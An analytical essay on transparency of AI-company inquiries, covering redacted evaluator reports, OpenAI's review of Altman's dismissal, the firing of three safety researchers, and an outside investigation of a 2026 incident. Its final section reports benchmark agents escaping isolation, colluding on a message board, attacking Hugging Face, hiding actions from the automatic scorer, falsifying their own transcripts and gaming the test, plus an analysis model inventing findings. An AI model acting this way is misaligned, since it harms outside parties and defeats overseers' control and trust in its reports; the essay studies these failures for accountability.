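| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Redaction of any non-public information, but no veto | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Review and approval of reports | Unclear |
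| OpenAI's usual practice, by its own account | Removal of secret details | That OpenAI made large cuts |

The new terms are an improvement for METR because it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Amodei's promise covered "key findings", so Anthropic kept it in a literal sense. The public can read METR's conclusions but has to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

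That trust is harder to justify for AI than for a company's accounts. An auditor can publish a one-page opinion because accounting rules define what the opinion means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI has no such rules yet. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. She thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, because other researchers need to see the evidence to argue about it. This is a strong objection to the present arrangement, even if every evaluator is honest. Publishing everything would also have drawbacks, so the best compromise may be for several independent groups to see the full evidence and publish separate conclusions.

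In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law. A law could stop a company from ending the arrangement after a critical report, but lawmakers would still have to decide who settles disputes about redactions.

### What a redaction statement can and cannot tell a reader

A *redaction statement* is an evaluator's note about what the company removed, or had the right to remove. It mainly helps readers decide how far to rely on the evaluator. METR wrote in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The published evidence should then be enough to support the conclusions, and readers can check whether it is. If a statement instead discloses that important evidence is missing, readers know they are relying on the evaluator's judgment.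 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also promises to describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

"Important to our conclusions" is narrower than it sounds, because the conclusions cover only what the evaluator was asked to examine. Suppose an evaluator examines whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the company deletes a passage about a customer data leak. The evaluator can truthfully report that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, and customers would never learn about the leak.

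A statement about redactions also covers only what the evaluator saw and wrote down. It doesn't cover documents that the company never provided, or a paragraph that the evaluator left out because she expected the company to delete it. It also may not reveal changes she made after the company commented on a draft. Jurkovic and colleagues handled this well by disclosing that they had made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but had not changed any conclusion.

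Where a company has a veto, readers can't tell from the statements on published reviews how many reviews it blocked. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews of a company, four of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The public then sees eight reviews, 25% of them critical instead of 40%. All eight could truthfully carry the statement that the company redacted nothing. Evaluators could largely solve this by announcing each review when they start it, as medical researchers do when they register a drug trial, so that people would notice if a review never appeared.

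## What did OpenAI's inquiries into its chief executive and its safety staff establish?

OpenAI has announced the results of two inquiries into its people without publishing the evidence behind either. In March 2024 it released a summary of about 400 words on the dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it had already reinstated. In October 2026 it explained in a few sentences why it had dismissed three safety researchers. Witnesses have since testified under oath about Altman's dismissal, so readers can compare the summary with evidence it omitted.

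### How the review of Altman's dismissal came about

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. They explained in a public post that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman resigned in protest, and hundreds of employees signed a letter asking for both men back, as Gerut (2024) recounted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. On 21 November the company agreed to rehire them.

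Most of the directors left as part of the settlement. Fortune (2023) reported that Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, would lead the new board and Larry Summers, a former U.S. Treasury Secretary, would join it. Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board certain to stay. Fortune's reporter thought Altman had secured a more favourable board. Taylor and Summers later wrote in The Economist that the old board had asked them to serve and that their first step was to commission an outside review. Both accounts could be right, since the old directors were handing over the company under heavy pressure from staff who wanted Altman back.

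The new board set up a special committee chaired by Taylor and Summers, which hired the American law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. Neither man had taken part in the dismissal, so neither had to defend it. But Altman had already been back for more than two weeks. If the lawyers had reported that he deceived the old directors, the committee would have had to consider dismissing him again, a few months after the first attempt had nearly emptied the company. Taylor and Summers may have kept an open mind, but a finding that he had not deceived the directors would have been much more convenient for them.

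### What WilmerHale examined

OpenAI described the inquiry's mandate as a review of "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. Such a review has to cover why and how the directors acted, but not necessarily whether Altman was fit to run the company.

The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. They also "evaluated various corporate actions", which OpenAI did not list. The work took three months, compared with the four weeks Vinson & Elkins spent on Enron. OpenAI said that "many" employees and directors cooperated, which implies that some did not, and a law firm can't compel anyone who has left to cooperate. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, did take part.

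Judged by what it covered, WilmerHale's review was a serious inquiry. It looked at the management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and at further issues the firm came across itself. Because the firm could add subjects, it could follow the evidence, which Enron's lawyers had agreed not to do.

OpenAI's published account was narrower than the inquiry. It never named the further issues or reported what WilmerHale concluded about any of them. Suppose the lawyers looked into a complaint that Altman had hidden a financial interest from the directors. OpenAI's summary would read the same whether they found the complaint false, true but minor, or true and serious but not serious enough to force his removal.

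### The summary, sentence by sentence

OpenAI first described the mandate, the documents and the interviews. It then wrote that the committee had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that the firm "briefed the Special Committee several times" on its progress and conclusions. OpenAI did not mention a written report. The findings follow the sentence about further issues.

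| What WilmerHale found, according to OpenAI | Whom the finding is about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal | Both | Who caused the breakdown |
| The old board's public post accurately recounted its decision and reasons | The old board | Whether the reasons were true |
| The old board expected to ease management problems and did not expect to destabilise the company | The old board | How bad the management problems were |
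| The decision did not arise from concerns about safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors, customers or partners | The old board | Whether anyone had grounds for such concerns |
| The old board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond | The old board | What a full inquiry would have found |
| The old board acted within its broad discretion | The old board | Whether dismissing him was wise |
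| Altman's conduct did not mandate removal | Altman | What he did, and how serious it was |

Only the last finding is a judgment of Altman's conduct. The others concern what the old directors thought, wrote and did, or their relationship with him. This follows from the mandate, which concerned an event the directors had brought about, but it means the findings contain almost nothing about what Altman did.

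WilmerHale's finding about the directors' public post comes closest to addressing whether Altman was candid. The directors had accused him of a lack of candour, and WilmerHale concluded that their post "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means the directors gave their real reasons, not that those reasons were correct. The finding is still useful, because many people in November 2023 suspected that the directors were hiding the real story. It also counts slightly against Altman, because "accurately" would have been a strange word to choose if the lawyers had concluded that he was always candid with the board.

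In OpenAI's wording, the finding covers only the "decision and rationales" in the post. The directors had also claimed there that their decision followed a "deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that they acted hastily and without a full inquiry. OpenAI's wording does not address that conflict.

WilmerHale's sentence about safety describes the old board's motives. The directors did not dismiss Altman out of concern that a product was dangerous or the company was moving too fast. But the finding doesn't rule out that some of his alleged dishonesty was about safety. If a chief executive gave his directors a false account of a safety check and they dismissed him for it, they would be acting on a loss of trust, and WilmerHale could truthfully write the same sentence.

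The two halves of the findings' last sentence match the two thresholds described earlier, what a board may do and what it must do. Both halves would be true whether the fault was trivial or grave. OpenAI also did not explain what would have "mandated" removal, which could have been the law, Altman's contract, or the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who applied the mission might set a much lower threshold for removing a dishonest chief executive than a court would.

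In news coverage that day, Gerut wrote that the review had absolved the board "while also finding that the board should not have fired Altman". WilmerHale's published findings contain no such judgment. Gerut also thought the findings ended speculation that Altman had done something nefarious, but they could not do so because, as she noted, OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

### The new board's own decision

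According to the summary's final paragraph, the special committee reviewed WilmerHale's findings, recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and expressed "full confidence" in both. The board agreed, and Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". Nothing OpenAI published suggests that WilmerHale gave an opinion on whether they were the right leaders. The verdict most people remember from March 2024, that Altman was cleared and should stay, therefore came from the directors.

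The board's unanimous support for Altman came from very few people. Apart from three new directors whose election OpenAI announced the same day, the board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Taylor and Summers, who chaired the committee advising the board, therefore held two of its three existing seats. D'Angelo's vote is more informative because he had been on the old board and had voted to dismiss Altman. He had seen the case against Altman at first hand, learned what WilmerHale found, and still supported him. Either the review had reassured him or he had concluded that OpenAI was better off with Altman whether or not Altman had been candid.

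The vote of confidence is weaker evidence about the secret findings if the directors did not feel free to vote the other way. Suppose that before the announcement someone thought it 50% likely that WilmerHale had found serious dishonesty, and that directors would express confidence 95% of the time after a clean review. If they would also do so half the time after a damaging one, because they feared losing the staff, the announcement should lower the 50% to about 34%. If they would do so only one time in ten, it should fall to about 10%. These directors knew that the company had nearly collapsed less than four months earlier, so 34% is probably closer to the truth, and their vote is modest evidence in Altman's favour.

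### The former directors answer back

In May 2024 two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist that they stood by Altman's dismissal. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports their argument that the board had to oversee the company independently and keep it to its mission of serving the public. They accused Altman of undermining the board's oversight and described senior staff's complaints about "a toxic culture of lying" (also quoted by The Decoder). In a podcast that month, Toner gave examples, including that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

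Toner and McCauley also objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its verdict and had not released the investigators' report. The first objection was sound. A law firm with access to the company's email could check a claim like Toner's example about ChatGPT in a day. If WilmerHale did check it, OpenAI could have published what it found without naming a witness or revealing a trade secret.

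Taylor and Summers replied a few days later that they did not accept the former directors' claims. They called the review careful, saying that WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, that Toner and McCauley had given ample input, and that the committee had considered this input before reaching its judgment. They added that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

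This is a reasonable defence of the process but a weaker one of the substance. Taylor and Summers could judge how Altman behaved after a scandal about his candour, when he had good reason to be careful, but not how he had treated the previous board. They also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing him, although the published finding is only that such concerns had not motivated the old board. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that their reply attacked a straw man, since the old board had complained about candour and had never claimed to act on an immediate safety issue. The public post of November 2023 supports him on this point.

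### Sutskever's memo

Much more evidence came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In October 2025, Musk's lawyer questioned Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist in 2023 and one of the directors who dismissed Altman. In the testimony, published online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

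Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email, and only to those three. He did not send it to Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". The directors were afraid of Altman too, which helps to explain why the old board never gave him a chance to respond, an omission that WilmerHale criticised. They still needed his side of the story, and could have hired their own law firm to put the allegations to him, and could have suspended him while it did so.

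At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever repeated the accusation. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In video testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Toner described "a pattern of behavior" and "no one single cause". She cited concerns about Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight.

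Both witnesses therefore confirm what WilmerHale found about the cause of the dismissal. Whether Altman actually lied is a different matter, and the memo was weaker on that than its length suggests. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took him through several claims:

- He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap.
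- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and it did not occur to him to ask Brockman.
- He accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, on the "DSB", a safety board that reviewed models before release. He never asked Kwon, and he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review.

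Sutskever told Eddy that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, but that he now understood the importance of first-hand knowledge. He said second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His account strongly supports WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted without a full inquiry.

The finding about safety settles little. One of the memo's examples of dishonesty concerned a safety review. If the allegation is true, Altman misled a colleague about whether a new model needed a safety check, and a director could dismiss him for that without thinking the model was dangerous. If it is false, Altman deserved a public statement saying so. Two short interviews, with Kwon and Murati, could have mostly established whether it is true. WilmerHale evaluated the issues brought to the old board's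 attention, which should include this one, but the public doesn't know what the firm concluded about it.

The number of accusers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who repeat one person's account add little to it. Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever's approach to her, and Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. Toner and McCauley did have some evidence of their own from how the chief executive treated them as directors, such as how they learned about ChatGPT.

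Sutskever later signed the letter supporting Altman's return and has said that he regretted his part in the affair, but neither amounts to withdrawing the accusation. In the deposition he recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever disagreed. He could have supported Altman's return to prevent the company's collapse while still believing that Altman lies.

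OpenAI's defenders can also point to motives. Sutskever now runs a rival AI company. He had once supported removing Toner from the board, after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, so the directors were not natural allies with a shared plan. Eddy's questions about Toner's links to people around Anthropic suggested that loyalty to a competitor might have influenced her. None of this affects whether the memo's statements were true, which documents and first-hand witnesses could show.

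### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had read memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Amodei left OpenAI years before the dismissal and now runs Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had taken the material as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

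Amodei's notes matter because he wrote them at a different time from Sutskever and, presumably, without relying on Murati's screenshots. Two separate records of the same complaint are better evidence than one record that several people share. But Amodei leads OpenAI's main competitor, and private notes record what their writer believed, so the claims in them are still allegations.

The article's most important claim for judging the 2024 review is that WilmerHale never wrote a report. OpenAI's own summary fits this, since it describes only briefings. If the claim is correct, Toner and McCauley had asked for a document that did not exist, and the three directors who joined in March 2024 would have had to rely on what Taylor, Summers and the lawyers told them about the findings. The risk that a written report would reach people suing the company was real, since Musk sued OpenAI about a week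 before the summary came out. But by going without one, the committee left no way for anyone to check its 400-word summary later.

In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), a podcast interview with the two reporters, the law professor Kate Klonick asked whether any of the legal issues they had raised would be enough to change OpenAI's course. By then, a year of reporting had made public far more evidence than OpenAI had released in 2024, but reporters can't question witnesses under oath or rule on what they find.

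The evidence supports almost all the findings that OpenAI attributed to WilmerHale. The directors did lose trust in Altman, they gave their real reasons, and they acted hastily on evidence they had not checked. The published findings include no conclusion on whether he misled them. He was probably less than open with the board on some occasions, since people who worked closely with him complained of this at different times and WilmerHale did not publicly contradict the old board's post. How serious this was is not known outside a small group of directors and lawyers.

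### The three safety researchers

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026 produced even less public evidence. OpenAI asked whether the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. On 9 October it said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It has not disclosed who investigated, what they read, or which policies they applied.

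The researchers asked whether OpenAI had punished them for working with outsiders, and so did some politicians. According to Nolan, Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote that the company appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they argued that they had acted within their jobs and the working norms of the time. In separate posts, each described the reason OpenAI had given for firing them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects these posts, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni's at more length.

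| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, as technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
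| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI disputes these accounts. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

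The researchers accept that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared material with outsiders, and that Wang opened an email not meant for her, but they deny that these were violations. They also deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and they deny sharing a memo meant for the board. They heard the memo allegation only as a rumour, and write that nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI's investigators relied on either allegation.

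Both sides could also be right. Suppose OpenAI's rules allowed Korbak to discuss the attack with METR but required a manager's approval for each internal document, and he sent one without asking. OpenAI could truthfully say that it dismissed him for breaking a rule and not for raising concerns, while Korbak could truthfully say that he lost his job because of how he helped an outside investigator. An inquiry limited to whether he broke the rule would find that he did, and would have no reason to examine whether the rule made the outside investigation harder.

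The dispute is mainly about what the rules were at the time. OpenAI calls them clear. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its policies "in real time". They add that Balesni discussed his work on limits across companies with directors and senior executives, and checked in with his managers. OpenAI could rebut this by producing a written rule that he had received and broken.

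Even a clear rule would not settle whether breaking it was the real reason for the dismissal. American employment lawyers test for pretext, a false reason that hides the true one, partly by asking how the employer treated other people who did the same thing. If ten researchers sent similar material to METR and OpenAI dismissed only those who had criticised it, the rule would look like an excuse, but if it dismissed all ten, the claim that it was punishing critics would be weak. Wang had helped to popularise "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. That might have made her unwelcome, but hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing, and the company did not dismiss them all.

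### What California's whistleblower law covers

The three people Casar called "whistleblowers" probably don't have the legal protection that word suggests. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but as Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out, a report to a private organisation such as METR doesn't count. A 2025 state law on the most advanced AI, SB 53, added protection for employees who assess catastrophic risks, but only for reports to authorities or to people inside the company.

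Bullock also thought that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. There is a good case for that view, because if employees could give company secrets to any private group they chose, a developer could hardly protect the details that would help an attacker or a competitor. But a government office may not have anyone who can interpret the logs of an AI system that has escaped its test environment, while METR does. A law could meet both concerns by protecting disclosures to evaluators whom a public authority has approved.

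The law fits these facts badly, because the three claim to have done the work that OpenAI assigned them, not to have reported a crime.

OpenAI published WilmerHale's finding that its old board had dismissed Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond, and most readers took that as a criticism. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, that a guard then took his badge and walked him out, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. OpenAI may have interviewed him earlier, and it described its investigation as thorough. An employer also has more reason to move fast when it fears that someone is leaking secrets. But if a chief executive should hear the allegations before losing his job, a researcher probably should too.

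In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with outside safety groups, including by setting out clearly how employees may work with them. In the memo, the research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, and OpenAI repeated that it would bring in outside evaluators. Agreeing to explain rules better does not prove they were unclear, but it raises doubt about the claim that the three broke "clear policies". OpenAI could settle whether the policies were clear by publishing them as they stood in September 2026, without revealing any of the information the researchers allegedly shared.

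## What was the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack asked, and what was it not asked?

OpenAI has published far more about what its AI agents did in July 2026 than about the conduct of its chief executive or its safety researchers. An agent is an AI model that can act by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a *benchmark* (a standard set of test tasks) called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but many got online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, and did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

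OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented their results on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own report.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. The investigators also searched for agents that had thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

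More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the total, and the 90% figure doesn't show how likely an OpenAI agent is to attack a company if it gets the chance. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so they could say little about why the others hadn't used it.

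### The seven questions

On 28 July METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which listed questions a thorough outside inquiry should ask when AI agents act against their developers' intentions. The next day, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on a mandate of seven questions. Six closely resembled questions on METR's list, and OpenAI requested the other.

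| Agreed question | Origin | Answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were any not meant for release? | METR's list | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use (about 5%) |
| What instructions did the agents have? | METR's list | To solve ExploitGym tasks, using only a specified flaw in each target |
| What were the key actions, and in what order? | METR's list | A detailed timeline, almost all of it from 7 to 13 July |
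| How did the agents reason, and how did this change? | METR's list | They most often joined the attack to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer |
| Did they take active steps to conceal their actions? | METR's list | Yes, mostly from the scorer and rarely from people |
| Did they collaborate significantly, and how? | METR's list | Yes, on projects that a single agent probably could not have completed |
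| Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour? | OpenAI | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible |

On the question of the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to pass that check, but OpenAI had not switched one on. This finding corrected a common account of the attack, given for example in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, that the goal was to steal the test's solutions.

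### What the investigators could not examine

The mandate left out at least the six subjects in this table. METR had put the first three on its own list, and OpenAI's report covered all six to some degree.

| Subject left out | OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack was part of a pattern | An "outlier scenario", though related episodes began in May |
| How the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating; OpenAI is changing it |
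| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | An experiment in which product safeguards made models behave better |
| How well the safeguards worked | Several proved insufficient; stronger ones are on the way |
| How far the intrusion reached | A list of systems reached at Hugging Face, at OpenAI and elsewhere |
| How well OpenAI investigated and planned its fixes | Early signals could have triggered a faster response; a separate review continues |

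The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their mandate did not include checking its claims. On most of these subjects, the public therefore depended mainly on what OpenAI said on 26 August, although Hugging Face had published its own technical account of the break-in on 29 July.

Much of this has an innocent explanation. According to The Decoder, METR had written that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Three people could not have traced a behaviour through months of training in the two days OpenAI first offered.

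Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the other omissions. It takes a few interviews to ask why staff let a test continue after a warning, and the investigators talked to nine OpenAI researchers anyway. All the questions that OpenAI accepted concerned the agents or the test, not the decisions of its own staff.

### Eighteen days out of eleven weeks

OpenAI set the period of the inquiry as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access on 26 June to the internal service where agents later built the message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators' records supported the end date, but their mandate did not include confirming the start date.

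The events in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* cover a much longer time:

- **8 to 26 May:** Agents in training tried to reach the internet, began leaving one another notes, and got online. An internal team noticed some of this.
- **26 June:** Agents gained administrator access to the internal service.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.
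- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' heavy use knocked the service offline, and OpenAI found the administrator-level break-in.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 to 13 July:** Agents built a new message board, got online again and attacked Hugging Face.
- **19 and 20 July:** Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI began to shut the activity down.

The agreed period covered 18 of the 74 days from 8 May to 20 July. The evidence covered even less, since virtually all the records that the investigators read came from 7 July or later, and they saw only one agent's record from before 6 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gave the period of the inquiry as 7 to 13 July, which is not the agreed period but roughly matches the dates of the evidence.

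The responders' advice of 27 June fell inside the agreed period, but the mandate covered only what the agents did, so the investigators could not ask why OpenAI let the test go on. They might have found an understandable mistake, or that warnings weren't reaching the people who needed them. OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, although its own responders had noticed an earlier version of it a week before. An outsider would want to know why that information had not reached the leaders.

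The end date also weakened the evidence from inside the period. The investigators worked from a 20 July copy of the message board. The day before, agents had gained access that probably made it fairly easy to delete or edit old messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that any had done so, partly because the agents had little reason to. But the investigators had no records from 19 July to check, because that day was out of scope.

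### How more access changed the findings

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice after their drafts described gaps in the evidence, bringing the total to six days. The main evidence was a set of *transcripts*, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions, as they wrote in their draft |
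| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with time to trace messages to their writers | How agents reasoned about ethics, and that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Who had organised the large projects, and that agents had altered parts of their own records |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and nobody outside the company could tell how much the search had missed. To test this, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and matched 25%. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%, which means the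 investigators had been trying to describe a huge joint operation from less than a third of it.

They repeated the test on the final set with messages of all kinds and linked 99 out of 100 to an agent. Given the sample size, the true share could be as low as about 95%, which is still very good.

The larger set also corrected a basic misunderstanding about PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages. The investigators had thought it was a stage in some project, but it was an agent's name, usually for one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If the inquiry had ended after two days, it would have had the same list of seven questions, but its report would have included little about who was organising the agents and would have missed that the agents themselves had made false entries in at least 96 transcripts.

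OpenAI deserves credit for this. It could have published the thin report of early August and called the inquiry complete.

### Limits that remained

The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had locked it away after the attack and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR's list of what outsiders should be able to do included running every model involved, recreating the misbehaviour in similar situations and searching the training data. The investigators could do none of this with the main model, so although they could read what the agents had done, they couldn't test whether the agents would do it again if one condition changed.

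They also relied on AI to do most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model processes. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or roughly 100 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At that length, three people working full-time would need more than 20 years to read 1,300 transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check, and they caught it missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. They never caught the model lying to them, but wrote that they could not rule it out.

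Readers raised this problem in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong. One asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model, or one whose internal workings outsiders can study. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could have run a freely available model on OpenAI's computers and had it re-read a random sample of them, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the pollution readings. A weaker model would also have made mistakes, but probably different ones.

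The known bias probably made the agents look better than they were. So the finding that they rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain than the counts of agents and messages, which the investigators could check against the board.

### Asking whether the test was to blame

OpenAI also asked whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and it had. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to pass, and many found the message board that way. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

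This is strong evidence that impossible tasks mattered, but it explains only part of what happened. Suppose a fifth of the questions on a school exam have no answer, and a group of students break into the examiner's office. An inquiry into whether the faulty exam contributed would correctly find that it did, but it would not explain why the students broke in instead of leaving those questions blank.

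In May, two agents misbehaved while working on tasks other than ExploitGym. On 8 May, an agent in training couldn't reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to break out to the internet. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing scientific file left a note asking other agents for it. These episodes were much milder than the attack on Hugging Face, but they suggest that the trouble comes from blocked tasks in general, which agents will also meet outside tests. The investigators could not use this evidence because May was outside the agreed period.

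This tendency probably came from training, which OpenAI did describe. Its researchers reviewed training records and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the research model. In one case an agent gained access to the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it, and received a reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also increased during one of those runs, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. OpenAI also said the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could already get online and leave one another notes.

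OpenAI disclosed the cause in training, but no outsider has checked that part of its account, whereas METR and Redwood have endorsed the part about the benchmark. The investigators could only mention one researcher's remark that training in teamwork might explain why agents took orders from one another, and add that they had no mandate to look into it.

The difference affects the remedy. One commenter on LessWrong, struck by the share of ExploitGym's tasks that were impossible, argued that developers should stop using the benchmark immediately. That may be sensible, and it would be easy, but a model that has learned to get round obstacles will do the same on other tasks. OpenAI's plan includes changes to training as well as to its tests, so the company evidently doesn't think the benchmark was the whole problem.

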